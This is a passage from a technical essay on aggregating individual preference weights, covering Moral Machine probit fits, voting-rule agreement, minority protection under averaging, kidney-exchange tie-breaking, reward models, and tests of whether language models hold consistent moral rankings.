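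The proof compares each ranking with its mirror image. Let a and b have fixed utilities μₐ and μ_b, with μₐ the higher. Suppose that, once random errors are included, a ends up with utility s and b with a lower utility t. The reverse outcome, in which a gets t and b gets s, is less likely by a factor of

exp(2(s − t)(μₐ − μ_b)),

which is never below 1. Every ranking with a above b is therefore at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b swapped. In a vote that follows these probabilities, b has no advantage over a that a reasonable rule could reward.

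With Borda and Copeland, the choice is also stable, meaning that removing losing options never changes the winner. This does not hold for real electorates. If half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v, the Borda winner is x. Removing u and v, which nobody ranked first, makes y the winner.

Plurality, Borda and Copeland agree when applied to the averaged model because averaging has already removed the disagreement between people, and the model treats all remaining variation as random error around one set of weights. The rules can disagree when applied to people's own rankings. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three options in the order a, b, c; 35 per cent rank them c, b, a; and 25 per cent rank them b, c, a. Plurality picks a, while Borda and Copeland pick b. Someone has to decide which result is fairer, and applying the rules to an averaged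 model hides that decision.

### The match with sampled votes

Noothigattu and colleagues ran 3,000 test decisions on the Moral Machine weights to find out how often the average and the vote differ. For each decision, they chose people at random, drew a ranking from each person's fitted model and found the Borda winner. The averaged weights gave the same winner in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options, falling to 95.1 per cent with ten. In simulations with five options, using the voters' true weights, agreement rose to 93.9 per cent as the number of voters grew.

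These percentages measure only how well the averaging step works. The vote and the average use the same fitted weights, so an error in those weights, a missing feature or a widespread prejudice would affect both. The two could therefore agree 98.2 per cent of the time and still produce morally terrible decisions. The 84.3 and 92.4 per cent reported earlier instead measure how well the learning step works.

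The high match suggests that no small group with very large weights controlled the average. This is somewhat surprising, since most visitors probably had separated answers. Perhaps the fitting program kept the vectors short, or the longest ones cancelled out by chance.

### The length of a weight vector as voting power

Person i contributes βᵢ·v/N to the average gap between two options. Doubling their weights doubles their influence, although it doesn't change which option they prefer in any dilemma. Large weights can reflect consistent answers, so averaging gives consistent people more influence.

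Suppose one person would choose option a 99.9 per cent of the time, and four others would each choose b 75 per cent of the time. The first person's utility gap is 3.09 in favour of a, and the other four have gaps of 0.67 each in favour of b, for a total of 2.70. The average therefore favours a, although b would get 60 per cent of the votes. Without a bound, the first person's influence on the average has no limit if their answers are separated. Ben's uncapped weight on feature 1 was 4.5 or 6.2, depending on the program's tolerance. These weights would outweigh five and seven people, respectively, who each favour less of feature 1 eight times in ten.

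The ℓ1 bound removes this problem but creates a smaller one, because people's weights can have different totals. Anyone with separated answers gets weights that sum to the bound B, while people who contradict themselves often get a smaller total. With B = 2, Ben's weights sum to 2 and Ann's to about 1.1, so his total is nearly twice hers. With B = 1, both totals are 1.

After one short session, a visitor who answered by tossing a coin probably contributes as much as one who thought hard about every dilemma. Someone who stays for many sessions and eventually contradicts themselves may contribute less, so answering more questions can reduce a person's influence.

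People with equal ℓ1 totals can still have unequal influence. If the features vary independently and with equal variance, the typical gap in a person's utility between two options is proportional to the Euclidean length of their weights. Someone who puts all their weight on one of 23 features therefore has √23, or about 4.8, times the influence of someone who spreads the same total evenly.

### Should longer vectors count for more?

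There is a reasonable case for averaging utilities. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) studies the extended Pareto axiom, which requires that if two separate groups each prefer a to b, the combined group does too. If individual utilities have a common normalisation and a mild richness condition holds, the only rules that satisfy the axiom are weighted averages in which everyone has a positive weight. The theorem doesn't determine how large each person's weight should be. If we average raw probit vectors, those weights depend on the noise in people's answers.

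People who agonise over the dilemmas tend to get short probit vectors, so a vector's length is a poor measure of conviction. This weakens any defence of the result that relies on firm convictions deserving more influence than faint preferences. It seems hard to justify giving people less say over matters of life and death because they found the questions difficult.

The obvious remedy is to rescale everyone's weights to the same length before averaging. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses both weights that sum to 1 and weights with a Euclidean length of 1. It treats these as equivalent descriptions of one person, but they are not equivalent when we average across people.

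Suppose Fay cares only about feature 1 and Gus cares equally about features 2 to 5. One option has an extra unit of feature 1, and the other has an extra unit of each of features 2, 3 and 4.

| Rescaling | Fay's gap for the first option | Gus's gap for the first option | Average favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 1 | −0.75 | first option |
| Euclidean length of 1 | 1 | −1.5 | second option |

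Euclidean length seems better for equalising influence because it doesn't penalise people for caring about many things. But it still depends on the units of the features, and either kind of rescaling amplifies noise. An indifferent person who answers hundreds of questions at random gets weights close to zero that point in an arbitrary direction, and rescaling gives those weights as much influence as anyone else's. A bound on Euclidean length might be a sensible compromise, because it shortens long vectors and leaves short ones unchanged.

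Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that summarising the population with a few weight vectors instead of one could improve accuracy. Their theorem about voting rules would then no longer apply, so the choice of rule would matter again.

### Pooling answers instead of averaging weights

A researcher could also skip the individual models and fit one set of weights to everyone's answers together. Each answer counts once, so a person's influence depends mainly on how many questions they answered. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider the ideal case, with unlimited data and a separate score for every option instead of a weighted sum. The logit model then ranks the options by their Borda scores, meaning how often each would beat a randomly drawn rival.

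That result doesn't carry over to weighted sums. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting pooled comparisons with the logit model or its broad generalisations fails basic axioms of voting theory, including Pareto optimality, which requires the group to prefer a to b if everyone does. Averaging individual weights always satisfies Pareto optimality, because an average of positive utility gaps is positive. This is an advantage of fitting each person separately, as long as the individual fits get the signs of those gaps right.

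Averaging fails a different test, pairwise majority consistency. If the majority preferences on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the rule must return that ranking. In the three-person example above, two of the three people prefer a, but the average chooses b. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method for learning a linear model that violates both requirements less often than the linear logit fit does.

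### How a minority fares under averaging

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how averaging people's weights affects a minority. They considered a population of two groups, with identical weights within each group. The minority makes up a share α < 1/2 of the population. Every weight vector has Euclidean length 1, and the options come from a distribution that is the same in all directions. People report their weights directly, so there is no estimation error.

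Disagreement is again proportional to the angle between two vectors, so when everyone is honest, the minority wins a share of the disputed cases equal to

(angle between the average and the majority's vector)/(angle between the two groups' vectors).

Working this out for three sizes of minority gives the following shares.

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes won, vectors 30° apart | 90° apart | 150° apart |
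|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

When the rule averages two groups' weight vectors, the minority always gets its way in a smaller share of the disputed choices than its share of the people, and the gap grows as the groups disagree more. When the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, most of the minority's vector shortens the average without changing its direction, and only the direction affects which option the rule chooses.

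However, proportionality is a demanding standard. If the same population voted on each dilemma separately, the majority would win every dispute. Averaging lets the minority win when it has much more at stake. For example, a 30 per cent minority wins when its utility gap is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the majority's. This seems to have happened seldom in the Moral Machine data. With two options, the Borda winner is the one with more votes, so a match of 98.2 per cent means that the less popular option almost never won.

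The shortfall also depends on the weight vectors having equal lengths, which the 2018 system didn't impose. If a 30 per cent minority chooses so consistently that its weight vector is twice as long as the majority's, and the two vectors are 90° apart, the minority wins 45 per cent of the disputes.

### When groups misreport their weights

Feffer and colleagues then let each group report any vector of length 1 to pull the average towards its true preferences. The majority can always find a report that makes the average point exactly in the direction of the majority's true preferences, whatever the minority reports.

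If a minority makes up 30 per cent of the group, its best reply is to report a vector at right angles to the average, which turns the average as far as possible. The majority responds by tilting its own report 25.4° away from its true weights in the opposite direction. The two groups' contributions perpendicular to the majority's true weights then cancel, because 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3, and the average points along those weights.

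This is a pure-strategy equilibrium, a pair of fixed reports from which neither group can gain by changing its own. Feffer and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than

180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)),

and that the majority then wins every dispute. The limit is about 155° for a minority of 30 per cent and 125° for one of 45 per cent. Beyond it, no pair of fixed reports is stable, because one group or the other always has a reason to change. This happens when the groups are close in size and almost diametrically opposed.

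The ℓ1 bound doesn't stop a majority from overriding a minority by misreporting its preferences. If each person's weights have an ℓ1 norm of at most B and the minority is a fraction α of the group, the minority's contribution to the average has a norm of at most αB, while the majority's can reach (1 − α)B. The majority can therefore cancel the minority's contribution and still push the average in its own direction. Without the bound, though, a single person could control the result by lying.

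How much this matters in practice depends on what people know. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not conspire, but each must know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. A Moral Machine visitor answering 13 random dilemmas knew neither, and couldn't report weights directly. Members of a hospital committee who know that their averaged weights will rank patients are in a much better position to exaggerate. The theorems cover only two perfectly uniform groups, though Feffer and colleagues maintain that the problems would persist if weights varied within groups.

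They consider several alternatives:

- Taking the median weight on each feature gives neither group a reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.
- The geometric median, the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors, is not generally proof against lying.
- Randomised dictatorship picks one person at random and applies that person's weights to everybody. Nobody gains by lying, and the minority wins its exact share of disputes on average. But it leaves grave decisions to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

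They also recommend discussion alongside voting, since no formula reconciles people who hold conflicting values. I think the discussion should come before the survey because it may change people's weights.

### What one or two answers per person can reveal

If we only need the average, we may not have to estimate each person's weights. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to identify the average weight vector of a large population, when each person's vector has a Euclidean length of 1.

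To see why, suppose the difference between the options is equally likely to point in any direction and people answer without error. The vector from the rejected option to the chosen one then points, on average, along that person's weights, and this average vector has the same length for everyone. Averaging one such vector per person therefore gives a fixed multiple of the average weights, which is enough to rank the options. Separation does no harm because this method doesn't fit individual models, and each person has equal influence because an error-free answer doesn't depend on the length of their weights.

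One answer from each person can't show how much people's weights differ. If 70 per cent choose the first option in one dilemma and 70 per cent do so in another, we don't know whether the same people would choose the first option in both. With enough people, we can identify the whole distribution of weights from two comparisons per person, or from one if each person also indicates whether their preference is strong.

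How utility varies across people matters to anyone who cares about inequality. Suppose one option gives everybody a utility of 0.5, while another gives half the population 1.2 and the other half 0. The averaged weights would select the second option because its average utility is higher, at 0.6. Its standard deviation is also 0.6, so a rule that subtracts half the standard deviation from the average gives it a score of 0.3. The same rule selects the first option, which scores 0.5 because its standard deviation is 0.

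Nearly every Moral Machine visitor answered at least two dilemmas, but the site's data don't meet the other conditions. The proofs assume that the researcher can construct a comparison in any direction of the feature space. This is impossible with the Moral Machine's features, because they are whole numbers and one of them, the total count, is redundant.

### Letting minorities block an option

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should accept at all, rather than which option is best. They give three reasons to reject an option: too few people approve of it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

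A basic rule for protecting minorities gives each group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and prefer more than a certain share of the other options to it. For a group that makes up 20 per cent of the voters, that share is 80 per cent, so the group can rule out roughly the fifth of the options it likes least, whatever everyone else thinks.

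They tested this and other rules on weights from the Moral Machine. They fitted a logit model with 24 features to the answers from each country, excluded countries with too little data or a poor fit, and treated each of the remaining 137 as one voter. Each of the 60 elections had 100 randomly generated policies as options. No rule they tried, including majority approval and a rule based on average utility, accepted a policy that a minority of countries could have blocked.

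This result offers limited reassurance. Fitting one model per country averages away the disagreements within that country, and every country has one vote, whatever its population. Dong and colleagues also had to generate the approvals from the weights, for example by assuming that each country approves of its favourite 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies. In all 60 elections at least one policy had unanimous approval, so there was little disagreement between countries to resolve.

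There was more conflict among individuals than among countries. A simulation used weights from 301 people in a kidney-allocation survey to generate 60 elections with 100 imaginary recipients each. In 37 of these elections, majority approval accepted at least one recipient whom a minority could have blocked. The rule based on average utility did so in 27. This is some evidence that averaging can override a minority's strong objections when the voters are people rather than countries.

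The basic blocking rule protects minorities but often accepts options that hardly anyone likes. In the typical kidney election, only 8 per cent of voters approved of the least popular recipient it accepted. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who approve. This version never accepts an option without majority approval, and it lets a 20 per cent minority block a quarter of the options instead of a fifth.

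A decision system could use such a rule as a filter and then apply the averaged weights to the remaining options. But the filter requires computing every person's utilities for every option, which averaging was meant to avoid. A transplant programme would have time for this computation, but a car with failed brakes would not.

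## Preference weights in reward models and other value learning

For a car with failed brakes, the averaged preference weights make up the entire objective. Preference weights have a smaller role in a kidney exchange, where they break ties. They have a larger role in a chatbot's reward model, because that model influences every answer the chatbot learns to give.

### Breaking ties between patients

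In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are medically incompatible with them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses survey answers to choose between sets of swaps that give the same number of transplants. Its program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. It then maximises the sum of the recipients' scores while requiring at least Q transplants.

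The scores came from the survey mentioned earlier, in which 289 people compared eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each participant judged all 28 pairs, and Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled 8,092 answers. In this model, people choose patient i over patient j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ), where pᵢ is patient i's score. Writing each score as e to the power of a utility gives the logit link.

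They also fitted a version in which the utility is a weighted sum of the three attributes. Its weights are about 2.4 for being young, 2.0 for drinking rarely and 1.2 for having no cancer. (The published table seems to list this version's scores against the wrong patients. They multiply together as a weighted sum requires only when read in order of patient number.)

The program used the scores from the version without attributes, which range from 1 for the most popular type of patient to 0.236 for the second and 0.003 for the last. The size of the scores, as well as their order, can affect how a tie is broken. Suppose one set of swaps saves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, while another saves two patients of the second type. The original scores favour the first set by 1.003 to 0.472, but scores that fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.993 would favour the second by 1.998 to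 1.993. In simulations, replacing the original scores with the equally spaced ones hardly changed who received a kidney. The results depended almost entirely on the order of the patient types, so errors in the trade-offs would have done little harm.

The order itself of the patient types greatly affected some patients' chances of a match. Over five simulated years, the program matched about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but the program matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type when it used them. Almost all of this change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient.

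*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) replaces the pooled scores with a normal distribution of weights across the population. Each time a pair joins the exchange, the program draws new weights from this distribution, much as randomised dictatorship would draw a person. In simulations, this raised the recipients' average position in the sampled rankings without reducing the number of transplants. But the program also uses these rankings to choose the matches, so the measure is biased in its favour.

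### The last layer of a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the case in which the reward for response a to prompt s is

r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a).

Here φ is the list of numbers that a pre-trained network computes just before its last layer, and θ is that layer's weights. If vᵢ is φ for the chosen response minus φ for the rejected one, the log-likelihood of n comparisons is

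ln σ(θ·v₁) + ln σ(θ·v₂) + … + ln σ(θ·vₙ).

This is the same as the log-likelihood for one Moral Machine visitor, with the logistic function σ in place of Φ. But the features have no names, and developers often keep training φ along with θ. The comparisons also come from many people, so θ doesn't describe any one person's values.

Zhu and colleagues bound the Euclidean length of θ by B, not its ℓ1 norm, and the length of each feature vector by L. The guarantee from their paper that Ge and colleagues extended to other links depends on both bounds. In full, it limits the error in the fitted reward gaps, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

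C·√((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n)), where γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M))

and M is a limit on the reward gaps. (They set M to LB. Since two feature vectors of length L can point in opposite directions, 2LB seems the right value, and they use it in a later theorem about rankings.) γ is 0.20 when M is 1 but 0.0066 when M is 5, so the same guarantee then needs almost 900 times as many comparisons.

The theorem assumes that the true θ lies within the bound. Wang and colleagues chose a bound far smaller than their simulated voters' true weights, so no theorem with this assumption shows that more answers would bring their estimates closer to those weights.

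In a reward model, an ℓ2 bound on θ, like an ℓ1 bound, guarantees an estimate when the answers are separated. But it stops limiting the rewards if developers train φ without a bound, because multiplying φ by ten and dividing θ by ten leaves every reward unchanged.

Pooling makes separation less likely when φ is fixed, because annotators contradict each other. A large network that can change φ may still find features that fit nearly every comparison, and the rewards then keep growing until training stops. This growth can affect the chatbot's behaviour. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its pre-trained version. According to a result that Dumoulin and colleagues cite, the ideal outcome of such training gives each response x a probability proportional to

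π(x)·e^(r(x)/τ),

where π(x) is its probability before the training and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and τ is 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the trained model gives the better one 73 per cent of their combined probability, and if the rewards double, it gives 88 per cent. The car, by contrast, would make the same choice if all its weights doubled.

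Good estimates for the pairs that people compared don't guarantee good decisions either. Suppose each response has its own reward, and one response won 90 of its 100 comparisons while another won its only comparison. The data on the second response are separated, so its fitted reward can grow as far as the bound allows, as Ben's weight on feature 1 did. A system that picks the highest reward may then choose the response it has the least evidence about.

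Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which picking the option with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. They instead judge each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, which penalises rarely compared options. In the same problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They argue that the penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model has a similar effect.

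### A separate weight vector for each person

Several reward models from 2025 and 2026 again give each person their own weights. Person u's reward is wᵤ·φ, where φ is a set of features shared by everyone and wᵤ is a short list of that person's weights. Learning φ takes a lot of data from many people. Once φ is fixed, fitting a new person's weights is the same problem that Noothigattu and colleagues faced, but with a logit link instead of a probit link.

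The features can be named or learned. *FaST* (2025) uses a named set, with a fixed scoring model for each feature, and fits a person's weights to their questionnaire answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns the features from comparisons, so people don't have to be able to state their criteria. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions from existing users and treats a new user's reward as a mixture of those functions.

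Learned features can include something a researcher would have forgotten to list, but they are harder to interpret. If the weights can take any values, one can mix the learned features together and adjust everybody's weights to compensate, leaving every prediction the same. A person's weight on a given learned feature therefore has no fixed meaning. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tries to make such models easier to interpret by separating what users have in common from the directions in which they differ. It also aims to improve predictions on data sets of diverse preferences, such as PRISM and Community Alignment.

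Separation is a problem again when a new person gives only a few answers. With five features and ten answers, even answers chosen by coin toss are separable half the time. By the rough thresholds given earlier for the probit link, someone whose answers agree with their fixed utilities 85 per cent of the time would need to give about 21 answers to avoid separation. *FaST* states its objective as the log-likelihood alone, with nothing to keep the weights finite when a person's answers are separable.

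*LoRe* avoids this by requiring a new user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which gives them an ℓ1 norm of exactly 1. The privacy calculation for B = 1 would therefore apply if the shared reward functions came from other people's data. Because weights can't be negative, the model can represent a user's dislike of what one reward function scores highly only through another function that scores the opposite highly.

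*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses an ℓ2 penalty instead of an ℓ1 bound and has each new user judge the pairs of responses for which the model's uncertainty is highest. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, models each person's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation with a Gaussian prior, and recommends this for users who have judged only a few pairs. Like the hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues, this method pulls unusual people's estimated weights towards those of the group. That seems harmless in image generation, where the person just gets a picture they like slightly less.

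### What a value means and how much it counts

Two people who disagree about whether a policy is fair may give fairness different weights or mean different things by it. The probit estimator can't distinguish these cases because the researcher fixes the features in advance. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn the weights and meanings separately in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each value's meaning, which they call its grounding, as a function that measures how well an action serves that value. A person's value system gives each value a weight.

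Their example is a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway although the city route is faster. They warn that the result depends on the units. If a researcher recorded time in half-units, the efficiency scores would double, and a driver with the same two-to-one weights would take the city route, which would total −9.2 against −9.6 for the motorway.

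The method extends to sequences of actions by adding up the scores of the steps. It learns the grounding from judgments about which of two sequences better serves a particular value, and the weights from the person's own choices. This works only if people largely agree on what each value means, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that people may not. Fairness, for instance, can mean an equal division of work or a balance between giving and taking.

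*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns one shared grounding for the values and sorts people into groups, each with its own non-negative value weights that sum to 1. The paper tests the method only in simulation, on 15 firefighter agents who balanced professional rules against saving lives at all costs and 28 driver agents who balanced reaching their destination, safety and comfort. Each agent supplied 100 comparisons about each value and 100 about its overall preferences, and the method could collect more during training. The group weights predicted 97 per cent of the firefighters' held-out overall preferences and 91 per cent of the drivers'.

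An earlier version of the method, which learned only from the initial comparisons, predicted about 92 per cent of the firefighters' preferences. But the behaviour trained on its rewards was useless, with a maximum loss of utility of about 45, compared with 0.1 for the new version. The new version avoids this problem by collecting preferences about the behaviour it is currently learning. So a reward function can predict choices between recorded examples well and still fail when a system searches for the actions that score highest.

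### Fitting preference models to a language model

Researchers can also put the pairwise questions to a language model instead of a person. Fitting Thurstone's model to the answers gives each option a mean utility and a variance, and the means estimate the language model's preferences. This is easier than with a person, because researchers can often read the exact probability of each answer from the language model without repeating the question. But the fitting procedure will return utilities even if the choices follow no consistent order.

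In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested directly for such an order. They asked five language models which of two situations was morally worse, each violating one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. Seven principles give 21 pairs. Testing every pair at six levels of severity, in both orders of presentation and on all five models, produced 60 sets of 21 probabilities. The table shows how many sets met each of three conditions.

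| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking gets at least half the probability in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking gets at least 90 per cent in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings produces all the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Thurstone's model with independent normal errors satisfies the first and last conditions because the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time and each draw of the random utilities produces a ranking. At least 47 of the 60 sets therefore can't come exactly from such a model. Some may come close, since the mixture condition is strict. If a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.99 each, a must beat c with probability at least 0.98, so 0.97 breaks the condition.

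The effect of presentation order is more worrying. Swapping the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok 4.1 ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model and followed a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

Most of this disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then met both the first and the last condition, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash met the mixture condition in none of its separate sets but met it once they were averaged. This is partly because averaging conflicting answers moves the probabilities towards one half, where the condition is easier to satisfy. With three options, probabilities between one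 third and two thirds can never break the condition. Anyone who fits utilities to averaged answers should therefore check that the separate sets have the same structure.

All five models answered without reasoning first, so newer models that reason first may do better. Human raters had judged the physical-harm situations more severe than the disloyalty ones at every level, which may explain where the two types rank but doesn't explain why the order of presentation mattered.

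### Predicting choices and deciding what is right

The main objection to all these uses is that a model of what people choose is not a model of what they ought to choose. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if an annotator follows the logit rule, the best-fitting reward is the logarithm of that annotator's "implicit preference distribution", plus a constant. More data make the reward match the annotator's choices more closely, including any prejudice in them, and training does not check whether those choices are right.

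Freedman and colleagues accept that people show racial and gender biases that they themselves reject, but argue that programming a moral theory into the computer also has problems. Ethicists disagree about which theory is correct, and a vague rule such as "Minimize harm" could lead to disaster if a computer decided that killing everyone would minimise harm.

They also used people's explicit moral views to restrict what the model could learn. Before collecting any choices, they asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Their instructions gave age as an example, which probably helped make it the most popular answer. They kept the three most popular attributes and left out race, so the model could not learn to use race directly. They warn that subtler bias may remain.

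Someone has to choose between equally large sets of transplants, and in existing exchanges a committee often sets the weights by an opaque process. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their own weights in a real exchange. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set the weights used there.

These replies are fairly convincing for breaking ties in a kidney exchange, where the weights concern three named attributes and can't reduce the number of transplants in a round of matching. They give much less support to a general reward model. Its learned features have no names, so nobody can simply delete race, and its scores shape answers to questions that the annotators never considered. Freedman and colleagues themselves say that a moral system should be able to show why an act is wrong, so that people can justify controversial decisions and check that the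 system works. A weight on age shows that age affected the choice of patient, but justifying that effect requires a separate argument.
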